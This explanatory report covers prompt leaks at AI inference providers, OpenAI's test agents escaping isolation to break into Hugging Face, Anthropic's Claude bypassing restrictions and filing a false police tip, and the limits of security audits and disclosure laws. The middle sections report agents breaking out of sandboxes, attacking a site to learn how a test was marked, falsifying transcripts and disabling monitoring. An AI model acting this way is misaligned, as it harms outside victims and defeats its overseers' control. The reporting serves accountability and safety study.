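Sending many prompts makes it easier to catch thieves who take only a few. If an attacker copies 1% of a provider's requests and tries one in ten of the keys in them, each planted key has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm. Sending 100 prompts would catch that attacker about 10% of the time, and sending 2,000 would raise that to about 86%.

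### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

Moore's team found that attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, which Dragos did not name. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). One break-in may therefore have gone unnoticed for up to four months.

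The largest theft involved about 200 Amazon keys in late October. For a few short periods, the attacker took every request the team sent to one provider, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The provider had rejected some of those requests before a model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic as it arrived.

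The attacker tested some keys within hours, then searched for files and more passwords and tried to create new users. If the keys had belonged to a real customer, a new account could have let the attacker back in after the customer cancelled them. On November 1, the attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking tool, to check which keys still worked. The same attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers, because someone used secrets from both on a single rented server.

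The providers processed the planted secrets alongside ordinary customers' requests, so the thieves almost certainly copied those requests too. The experiment can't show how many, because real prompts don't trigger an alert when someone reads them.

### Reading prompts without breaking in

Dragos also found leaks in a marketplace where the seller offering the lowest price runs the customer's request. A seller can turn on logging and keep every prompt they receive. The sellers the team traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the team's servers.

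Customers could end up using this marketplace without choosing to. One of the stolen keys had gone through a router, a company that passes requests on to providers. That router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, though it has since told Dragos that it stopped doing so. When the team traced about 2,000 request paths, it found several hundred systems it could not identify. It also found a seller that secretly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt, which could change the model's answers.

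A Chinese AI developer, which Dragos did not name, collected links on a much larger scale. Between July and October, its systems visited the links in more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. The same systems visited links in prompts sent to American companies that host the developer's models, so those prompts were reaching the developer too. Somebody also tried to copy private code repositories, but only those mentioned in prompts sent to that developer's models.

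In another case, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team sent it. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy. The Hacker News concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt, though a stored list of links would also explain it.

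A large US provider also kept data. It was still visiting a planted link more than two months after the team had sent the link in a single request to the provider's search service.

### What the companies admitted

Many customers reach inference providers through OpenRouter, which routes requests to more than 600 models from more than 80 providers, according to Rašić's *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (2026). Three days after Moore published his results, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautions, so 125 is not a count of leaks.

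OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers and is checking whether they forward requests to third parties. Endpoints that lost their ZDR status must pass validation to get it back. If OpenRouter follows through, its customers will have better evidence of whether a provider keeps prompts private than the provider's written policy.

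By December 1 OpenRouter still had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, notes that neither company has said whether these are the three providers that attackers broke into. People who buy from one of the three directly or through another router may therefore still not know that anything is wrong.

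Some of the affected companies have come forward. Together AI said that its own coding agent had put a credential in a public code repository (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). Somebody used the credential to download customers' prompts from a private repository, where Together had kept samples for software testing. The samples, most of which came from four days in June and July, included five of the researchers' fake credentials. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts.

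Phala's breached server had been handling live requests without its full protections. Phala said the exposure affected requests for one DeepSeek model that arrived through OpenRouter between October 21 and November 8. Another provider, Novita, said a routing error had sent more requests to MiniMax's own service than customers intended, and that third parties might have read or stored them, but it did not say when this happened.

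On November 24, the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and visited some of them. Some of those requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax said that, apart from the visits to the links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. This resembles what Dragos observed at the unnamed Chinese developer, but Dragos has not said that the developer was MiniMax.

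MiniMax has turned the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. Deleting them protects customers from a later leak but also removes evidence that an outside investigator could have used to check MiniMax's account. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

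### Why zero data retention fails

ZDR limits what a provider stores, but an ordinary provider still has to process the prompt in readable form to answer it. An attacker inside the provider's systems can copy the prompt then. In two of the three break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR.

That is a little too strong, because ZDR still protects prompts sent before the break-in. If a provider normally keeps prompts for 30 days, an intruder with one day of access could take 31 days' worth, but only one day's worth under ZDR. Over 18 days, about as long as the exposure at Phala, the intruder could take 48 days' worth without ZDR and 18 with it. Over four months, the figures are about 150 and 120. So ZDR is most useful at a provider that catches intruders quickly, which none of these three did.

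The promise can also have exceptions that customers overlook. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, says in its documentation that files uploaded through one of its interfaces stay on the server until someone deletes them, so ZDR does not cover them. A clinic that chose ZDR and then uploaded a patient's records this way might not realise that the server still had a copy.

Resale weakens the promise further. OpenRouter tells customers its ZDR setting ensures that their prompts go only to providers that do not store their data. But in its privacy policy, which ConductAtlas quotes, OpenRouter disclaims control over and responsibility for what models do with prompts. A provider may then pass the request to a reseller that has made no promises to the customer.

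Every company a prompt passes through can read the whole prompt and answer, and the customer may not know how many companies there are. If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping a prompt private, a prompt that passes through five has only about a 77% chance of staying private.

Rašić calls the ZDR flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and advises customers to choose exactly which providers receive their requests. This is good advice, though it can't protect them from a provider that secretly forwards requests. He also argues that there was no security breach and the system was working as designed. That is a fair description of the marketplace, where anyone could become a seller and turn on logging, but it doesn't account for the three break-ins.

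OpenRouter's customers can also exclude providers that may store data. A separate setting excludes providers that train on prompts, but it still allows those that keep prompts without training on them. Dragos suggests sending sensitive material directly to the company that runs the model, which removes the intermediaries but not the risk of a break-in. Running a model on one's own computer avoids both problems, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950.

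People who use an app built on someone else's model usually can't make these choices, because the app's developer picks the provider. The break-ins at Fireworks exposed some users' chats with Notion's AI assistant, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

### Can others repeat the test?

Dragos sells threat detection and help responding to break-ins, so alarming findings are good publicity for it. Moore's full title ends with "Your AI supply chain needs canaries". Dragos also withheld the providers' names, which makes many of its findings hard for outsiders to check.

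The companies' own statements support some of the most important findings. Together found planted credentials among the prompts it had lost, Phala confirmed that an attacker had taken over a server, and MiniMax admitted visiting links from ZDR requests. These admissions were bad for business, so the companies had little reason to invent them. The public evidence for the marketplace sellers and the Feishu chat is weaker because it comes mainly from Dragos.

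Other customers can run the same kind of test by putting a key to an empty Amazon account in a prompt and setting an alarm that goes off if anyone uses it. The provider doesn't have to open its systems or agree to an audit. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* proposes a related method that lets website owners use unique tokens to find out which scrapers supply text to which language models. New tests could show whether a provider is still leaking prompts, but they couldn't confirm a break-in that has already ended.

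Publicity may make such tests less sensitive. Thieves who have heard of canary tokens may be more careful with stolen keys, and a dishonest provider could keep prompts without opening the links in them. That caution would partly protect real customers' keys, because a thief can't easily tell whether a key is bait without trying it. It would not protect a patient's diagnosis, which a thief can read without raising an alarm.

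## The Hugging Face break-in: how a security failure was disclosed

The inference providers that Dragos found leaking prompts learned of their break-ins from an outsider. Something similar happened to OpenAI in July 2026, except that the intruders were its own AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The public learned the story in pieces over four months, first from Hugging Face, then from OpenAI, outside investigators and the state of California, and their accounts are not entirely consistent.

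### The victim spoke first

Hugging Face published the earliest public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, three days after the intruder's last recorded action. An autonomous AI system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and checked that its published software was clean. It had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, started replacing passwords and keys, and told law enforcement.

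Hugging Face said it did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data or whose AI model was behind the attack, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Waiting until it could answer every question would have delayed that warning. It also mentioned improving its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on "any day of the week". The attack had run over a weekend, so the old alerts were probably slower.

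The company then published a technical report, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates to July 27. According to the extract quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the report covered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The customers' names do not appear to be public. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that readers need separate statements about what the agents read, changed and published. The agents read a small number of code repositories and gained permission to change them, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. However,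 OpenAI later said that some of its agents had copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

### OpenAI's admission and its later additions

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the break-in, which Hugging Face could not have worked out from its own records. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It also said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

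The California Attorney General's Office gives a different version in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in which OpenAI realised it had lost control only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains how both versions could arise. On July 16, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was among the victims. On July 19, OpenAI began investigating an attack on its own systems. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same.

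OpenAI noticed the trouble on its own network but took too much credit in its announcement. By the time of its alert, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days and public for three.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's next update was seven bullet points, which Forlini (2026) contrasted with Hugging Face's 23 pages in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In the update, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it had found a few more such cases in other tests. OpenAI also said it had never intended to release its more capable model, which it had described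 as "pre-release" on July 21.

OpenAI published the fullest account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet and exchanging messages without permission. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand why the messages mattered, and testing resumed within days. OpenAI had software to monitor its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

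| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see agents breaking out of their restrictions | Late May | August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 |
| OpenAI realises that its agents did it | July 20 | July 21 |
| Agents enter accounts on four other services | July | July 28 |
| Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | July 19 | August |

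OpenAI said it had locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Staff who receive an alert of the highest severity must now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

It also said that the events "did not affect OpenAI customer data". This assurance is narrow, because the customers whose datasets the agents accessed were Hugging Face's. Xinhua's report of the assurance left out the word "OpenAI", which makes it sound much broader, although the next paragraph mentions the five datasets.

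### What METR was allowed to check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were running the internal model, and 5% were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

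OpenAI said in July that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was marked. OpenAI largely agreed in its August account and added that the agents had misunderstood the marking, so the attack did not improve their scores.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigation's limited scope matters more. OpenAI restricted it to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on July 19. The investigation also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the planned repairs. METR's report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI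 has fixed the problem.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR marked the important redactions, including one about how OpenAI trained and used the main model, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions.

At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps in this set, and on their third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test whether the new collection was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is much better than relying on OpenAI's assurance, because if a tenth of the messages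 had come from missing agents, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included some.

Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. By the day before OpenAI copied the messages, the agents had also gained control of a system that held them, so they could have altered some. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. Because there was so much to read, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR acknowledged that this model, which had been involved in the attack, might have given a misleading picture.

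METR was just as open about its own incentives. It knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The board investigates American air crashes whether or not the airline invites it, so a harsh report doesn't put its future access at risk.

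In July, METR had called for AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### California's allegation and OpenAI's reply

State officials investigated OpenAI on their own initiative. Alabama opened an investigation in August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

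According to Xinhua, California says in the lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These figures are the lawsuit's main addition to the public record.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

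He has a point about being singled out, since METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. But this doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safety, and the reply that Boone quotes doesn't address the 80 incidents. There may be an innocent explanation, since many of the incidents could have been brief and harmless, and OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. A list describing each incident in a sentence would let outsiders judge whether the unpublished ones mattered.

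California's account needs the same caution, because its allegations rest on "information and belief" and no court has ruled on them. The state's lawyers also write that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the early signs, without saying which. The difference matters because ignoring a warning is reckless, while missing one may result from poor communication between teams. OpenAI's August account describes missed signs, and California has not yet proved that the company ignored them.

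California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though the court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and these demands probably matter more.

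Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to turn off monitoring. Critics could quote this disclosure, as they could Anthropic's admission about state hackers. But California also alleges that OpenAI kept silent about more than 50 incidents, an accusation the company would not face if it had disclosed them all.

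### Anthropic and the false tip to police

In October, Anthropic made its own disclosure. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, during tests and internal work, took actions Anthropic had not intended on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

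In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They were right to object, because a more plausible tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person during those two months.

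Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have reported the problem first, which makes its disclosure more creditable, although OpenAI's troubles had already led Anthropic to search its old records. The lack of an outside report also makes the disclosure harder to check. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face had its own evidence of what the agents had done and published it a month before OpenAI's full report, so OpenAI's account had to be consistent with it. The owners of the websites that Claude used may not have noticed anything, so Anthropic's records are the main evidence that the impact was minimal.

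Both companies look faster if the delay is measured from when they understood what had happened. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public the next day, about eight weeks after the first warning signs in May. A company with poor monitoring can report every incident promptly after discovering it and still leave victims uninformed for months, and a legal deadline that runs from discovery would not prevent this.

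OpenAI's admission about May is among the most believable parts of its account, because it is unflattering and METR had no mandate to look into that period. OpenAI deserves less credit for candour in admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement and was investigating it with outside specialists, so staying silent would have been a large risk.

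## What audit certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 show

An outside auditor examined OpenAI's security controls for the year to June 30, 2026, according to the company's *Trust Portal*. Eleven days after that year ended, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The audit could still have been sound, because it covered the products OpenAI sells to businesses, and the agents were running in a research test. Many businesses and government agencies ask for an audit like this before they buy. How much they learn from it depends largely on what the company chose to include.

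### How a SOC 2 audit works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC reports to help customers judge the risks of outsourcing, according to its *System and Organization Controls*. Its criteria for SOC 2 fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditing firm Linford & Co explains in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that only security is compulsory. OpenAI's audit covers every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately.

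The company makes most of the other choices, including which products to include and how to design controls that meet the criteria. If a criterion calls for limits on who can reach sensitive systems, the company might have managers review everyone's access each quarter. The company also hires and pays the auditor, which must be a licensed accounting firm. Linford & Co describes a vendor that wrote its own "SOC 2" without hiring an auditor.

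In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 2 report includes the auditor's tests and their results, according to the audit firm RSM.

Auditors usually test a sample. Suppose a company gave 1,000 people access to a sensitive system and skipped the required approval for 20 of them. An auditor who checked 25 cases at random would miss all 20 about 60% of the time. That miss rate is tolerable for checking whether the company generally follows its own rules, but a thief may need only one of those 20 accounts.

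Companies usually show a SOC 2 report only to customers and serious prospects. SOC 3 is the public version, and the audit firm Schellman notes that it leaves out the test results. An auditor can give a favourable opinion even if some tests failed, so a reader of the public version can't tell how many failed.

### ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and FedRAMP

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to identify its risks, choose controls to reduce them and keep checking that the controls work. The standard lists 93 possible controls, and a company may leave some out if it explains why. The company also chooses the scope, which could be the whole business or a single service. It then pays a certification body to carry out the audit. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

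ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It covers concerns such as bias, transparency, privacy and security (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing these risks, but not that its models are safe.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says that such certificates provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That is fair if "frameworks" means the process for managing risk. Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate and also admits that sophisticated state hackers could steal its weights. The two are consistent because ISO 27001 lets a company decide which risks to accept.

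FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. Its three levels reflect how much harm a breach could do: limited at Low, serious at Moderate, and severe or catastrophic at High. The cloud company usually pays an outside assessor to test the service, but the government sets the requirements and decides whether to authorise it. This is an important advantage over SOC 2 and ISO 27001 because the customer, rather than the seller, decides what is good enough.

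### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list

All three companies advertise similar certificates. The table draws on OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) and *Security & privacy* (undated), lists from Anthropic and Google Cloud, and Gupta and Rison's announcement *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP High* (2025).

| Company | SOC | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | FedRAMP |
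|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | Yes | Yes | Low and Moderate, for separate government versions |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 | Yes | Yes | Not on its list |
| Google | SOC 2 and SOC 3, for Gemini for Google Cloud | Yes | Yes | High, for services including generative AI on its Vertex AI platform |

Most of these certificates don't cover the chatbots that ordinary people use. OpenAI lists eight business products and no personal ChatGPT plans. Six of the eight have SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a related privacy certificate. Anthropic also limits its list to commercial products. OpenAI's ISO 42001 certificate is an exception, since it covers consumer products too.

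Coverage can also vary within one product. Google Cloud's *Compliance certifications and security controls* excludes AlphaEvolve, the company's system for designing algorithms, from FedRAMP Moderate and High. An earlier version of the page also excluded the coding tool Antigravity from the company's SOC reports and ISO certificates. An employee who saw the main product's certificates could easily have assumed that they covered both tools.

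Some badges involve no auditor. OpenAI writes that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its business products, but the badge on the same page reads "Level One Self-Assessment". OpenAI publishes its ISO 27001 certificate, but only people with an account on its portal can read its SOC 2 report.

### Apple's SOC 3 report

Apple issues a SOC 3 report on Private Cloud Compute every quarter, covering the previous 12 months, so only three months are new in each report. In the report for May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026, Ernst & Young (2026) examined the provisioning system, which Apple uses to decide which servers may join the service.

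Provisioning matters because a phone sends questions only to servers that Apple has certified. An attacker who obtained a certificate for a doctored server would be much closer to reading people's questions. Each server must pass five checks before Apple certifies it. Apple checks that the server contains genuine Apple chips, that nobody has altered it since it left the factory and that its software matches the transparency log. People from three separate Apple teams must take part whenever Apple issues certificates, sometimes for thousands of servers at once.

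Apple's management claimed that, throughout the year, its controls over this system were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that Apple met its commitments on security, processing integrity and confidentiality. In auditing, reasonable assurance means a high degree of confidence but not certainty. Ernst & Young agreed with management's claim on June 25, 2026.

A reader can conclude that Apple has a demanding procedure for admitting servers and that an outside firm found that it worked over the course of a year. The audit fills a gap in Apple's other evidence, because researchers can inspect the published software and a phone can check a server's certificate, but neither check shows whether Apple's staff followed the rules when they issued the certificate.

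The report doesn't support the broader conclusion that Private Cloud Compute is secure. Ernst & Young gave no opinion on Apple's overall cybersecurity programme or on the performance or integrity of its AI services. It also didn't check the locks, guards and cameras at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, three data-centre companies that physically secure the system. Apple instead reads those companies' own SOC reports once a year.

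The report lists Apple's promises, including one to keep a question only as long as the server needs it. But the procedures Apple describes in detail are mostly about certifying servers, and without the test results, a reader can't tell how thoroughly the auditors tested the promise to delete questions. NCC Group's public review of Google's rival service, by contrast, listed its findings.

The audit period ended before Apple extended the service to Google's data centres in June 2026, so the opinion doesn't cover the machines there. Even for Apple's own servers, Ernst & Young warn that controls may fail because of design flaws in components, failures at suppliers, or persistent attackers with advanced technical means. Such attackers would include most foreign intelligence services.

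Anyone can download the report, but Ernst & Young wrote it for Apple, Apple's enterprise customers and members of one of Apple's security research programmes. Other readers have to agree not to rely on it or share it, and to give up any legal claim against the auditors. These conditions apply to most iPhone owners, whose questions the system is supposed to protect.

### New standards for AI

The standards body ETSI adopted a European standard for AI security, EN 304 223, on December 8, 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. It builds partly on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it, and Estonia did so in December 2025.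 The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation. Compliance is therefore voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it.

The ETSI standard requires developers to publish a clear policy on how outsiders can report security flaws. Anyone can check this in a few minutes. It also requires "proportionate protections" where model weights could be confidential. This is much harder to check, because the standard doesn't specify which attackers the protections should stop. A developer at RAND's SL2 and one at SL5 could both say that they comply. The standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them.

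In January 2026, ETSI (2026) said that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing, and published a method for automated, continuous checks. The criticism applies especially to Type 1 reports, but an annual Type 2 report can also go out of date quickly.

NIST is further behind with its own AI overlays, which add to the same SP 800-53 catalogue as the SL5 draft. In January, it published an outline with sample controls and planned to issue the first public drafts by the end of June. On October 20, the project page still listed only the outline, under a new name, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order in September had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

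Under one sample control, AC-06, organisations should give each person, program and AI agent only the access needed for its task. NIST suggests considering separate identities for services and training systems instead of shared accounts. If an agent deletes someone's files, the log should then show which agent did it.

The SL5 draft uses another sample control, SC-07(10), to limit how fast weights can leave a building. NIST applies the same control to people who extract secrets by using the model. NIST suggests testing whether an attacker can extract training data from a model by feeding it chosen data.

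Both samples come from the overlay for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. NIST plans separate volumes on generative AI and on developers' own security, the second of which should matter most for model weights. NIST says that organisations may use "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like.

### Do certified companies behave better?

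Privacy seals, an older kind of certificate, provide some useful evidence. In the 2000s, companies such as TRUSTe sold these seals to websites, which could display them to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million of the web's most popular sites to test whether those with seals deserved more trust.

Edelman used data from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a different email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. The software also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. By these tests, 94.6% of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of the sites without one. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The difference remained when Edelman took account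 of the sites' popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

A certificate should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious.

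Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide were especially keen to get a seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and charged up to $7,999 a year. Edelman wrote in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers earned money for each certificate they issued and nothing for turning an applicant away. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

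A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. Of its 287 certified sites in the sample, three were untrustworthy. At the rate for uncertified sites, about seven would have been, so luck might explain some of the difference. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 certificates by the time of the study and later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. Both claims could be true even if Edelman was right, because a bad site may improve enough to earn a seal and still be worse than the average site that never applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's rules mostly did not restrict. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

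SOC 2 should be less vulnerable to adverse selection. The auditor is a licensed accountant who has to test the controls. Many business customers also demand a report from every supplier, so careful companies apply as well as dubious ones. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

### The case for basic discipline

The accounting firm GBQ, in *SOC Reporting Services*, markets SOC 2 as a competitive advantage and as evidence of "robust data protection practices." A more modest argument for certificates, close to the one TRUSTe made, is that preparing for an audit forces a company to do tedious but necessary work and keep proof that it did so.

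Apple expects its data-centre suppliers to cancel a departing employee's physical access within 24 hours, review everyone's access each quarter and keep camera footage for 90 days. These controls are typical. They would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service, but companies tend to neglect them when nobody checks.

Neglect of this kind contributed to some of the leaks in 2026, including those involving NEAR AI's missing administrator password and Together AI's exposed credential. A good audit might have prompted either company to look for the problem, if the audit covered the affected system and the auditor tested the right control.

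Certificates are better evidence of protection against amateurs and ordinary criminals than against states. They also do little to help a buyer choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. A buyer may learn more when a small inference provider that handles customers' prompts can't produce either.

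## Laws that make AI developers disclose their security

Companies get audit certificates mostly because their customers ask for them, but the European Union, California and New York have rules that require the developers of the most capable AI models to explain how they protect the models' weights. The rules differ most in how much officials get to see. None of the rules would require a developer to tell the public if a foreign government stole an unreleased model.

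The security rules mainly cover models. Privacy laws cover people's conversations with chatbots, and the Chip Security Act would cover the location of chips.

### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2, 2025. The European Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2, 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither date has changed since a July 2025 guide, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), listed them.

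The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose a "systemic risk", but the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Developers that haven't signed must show another way that they comply with the act.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. His office said it "builds public trust", according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

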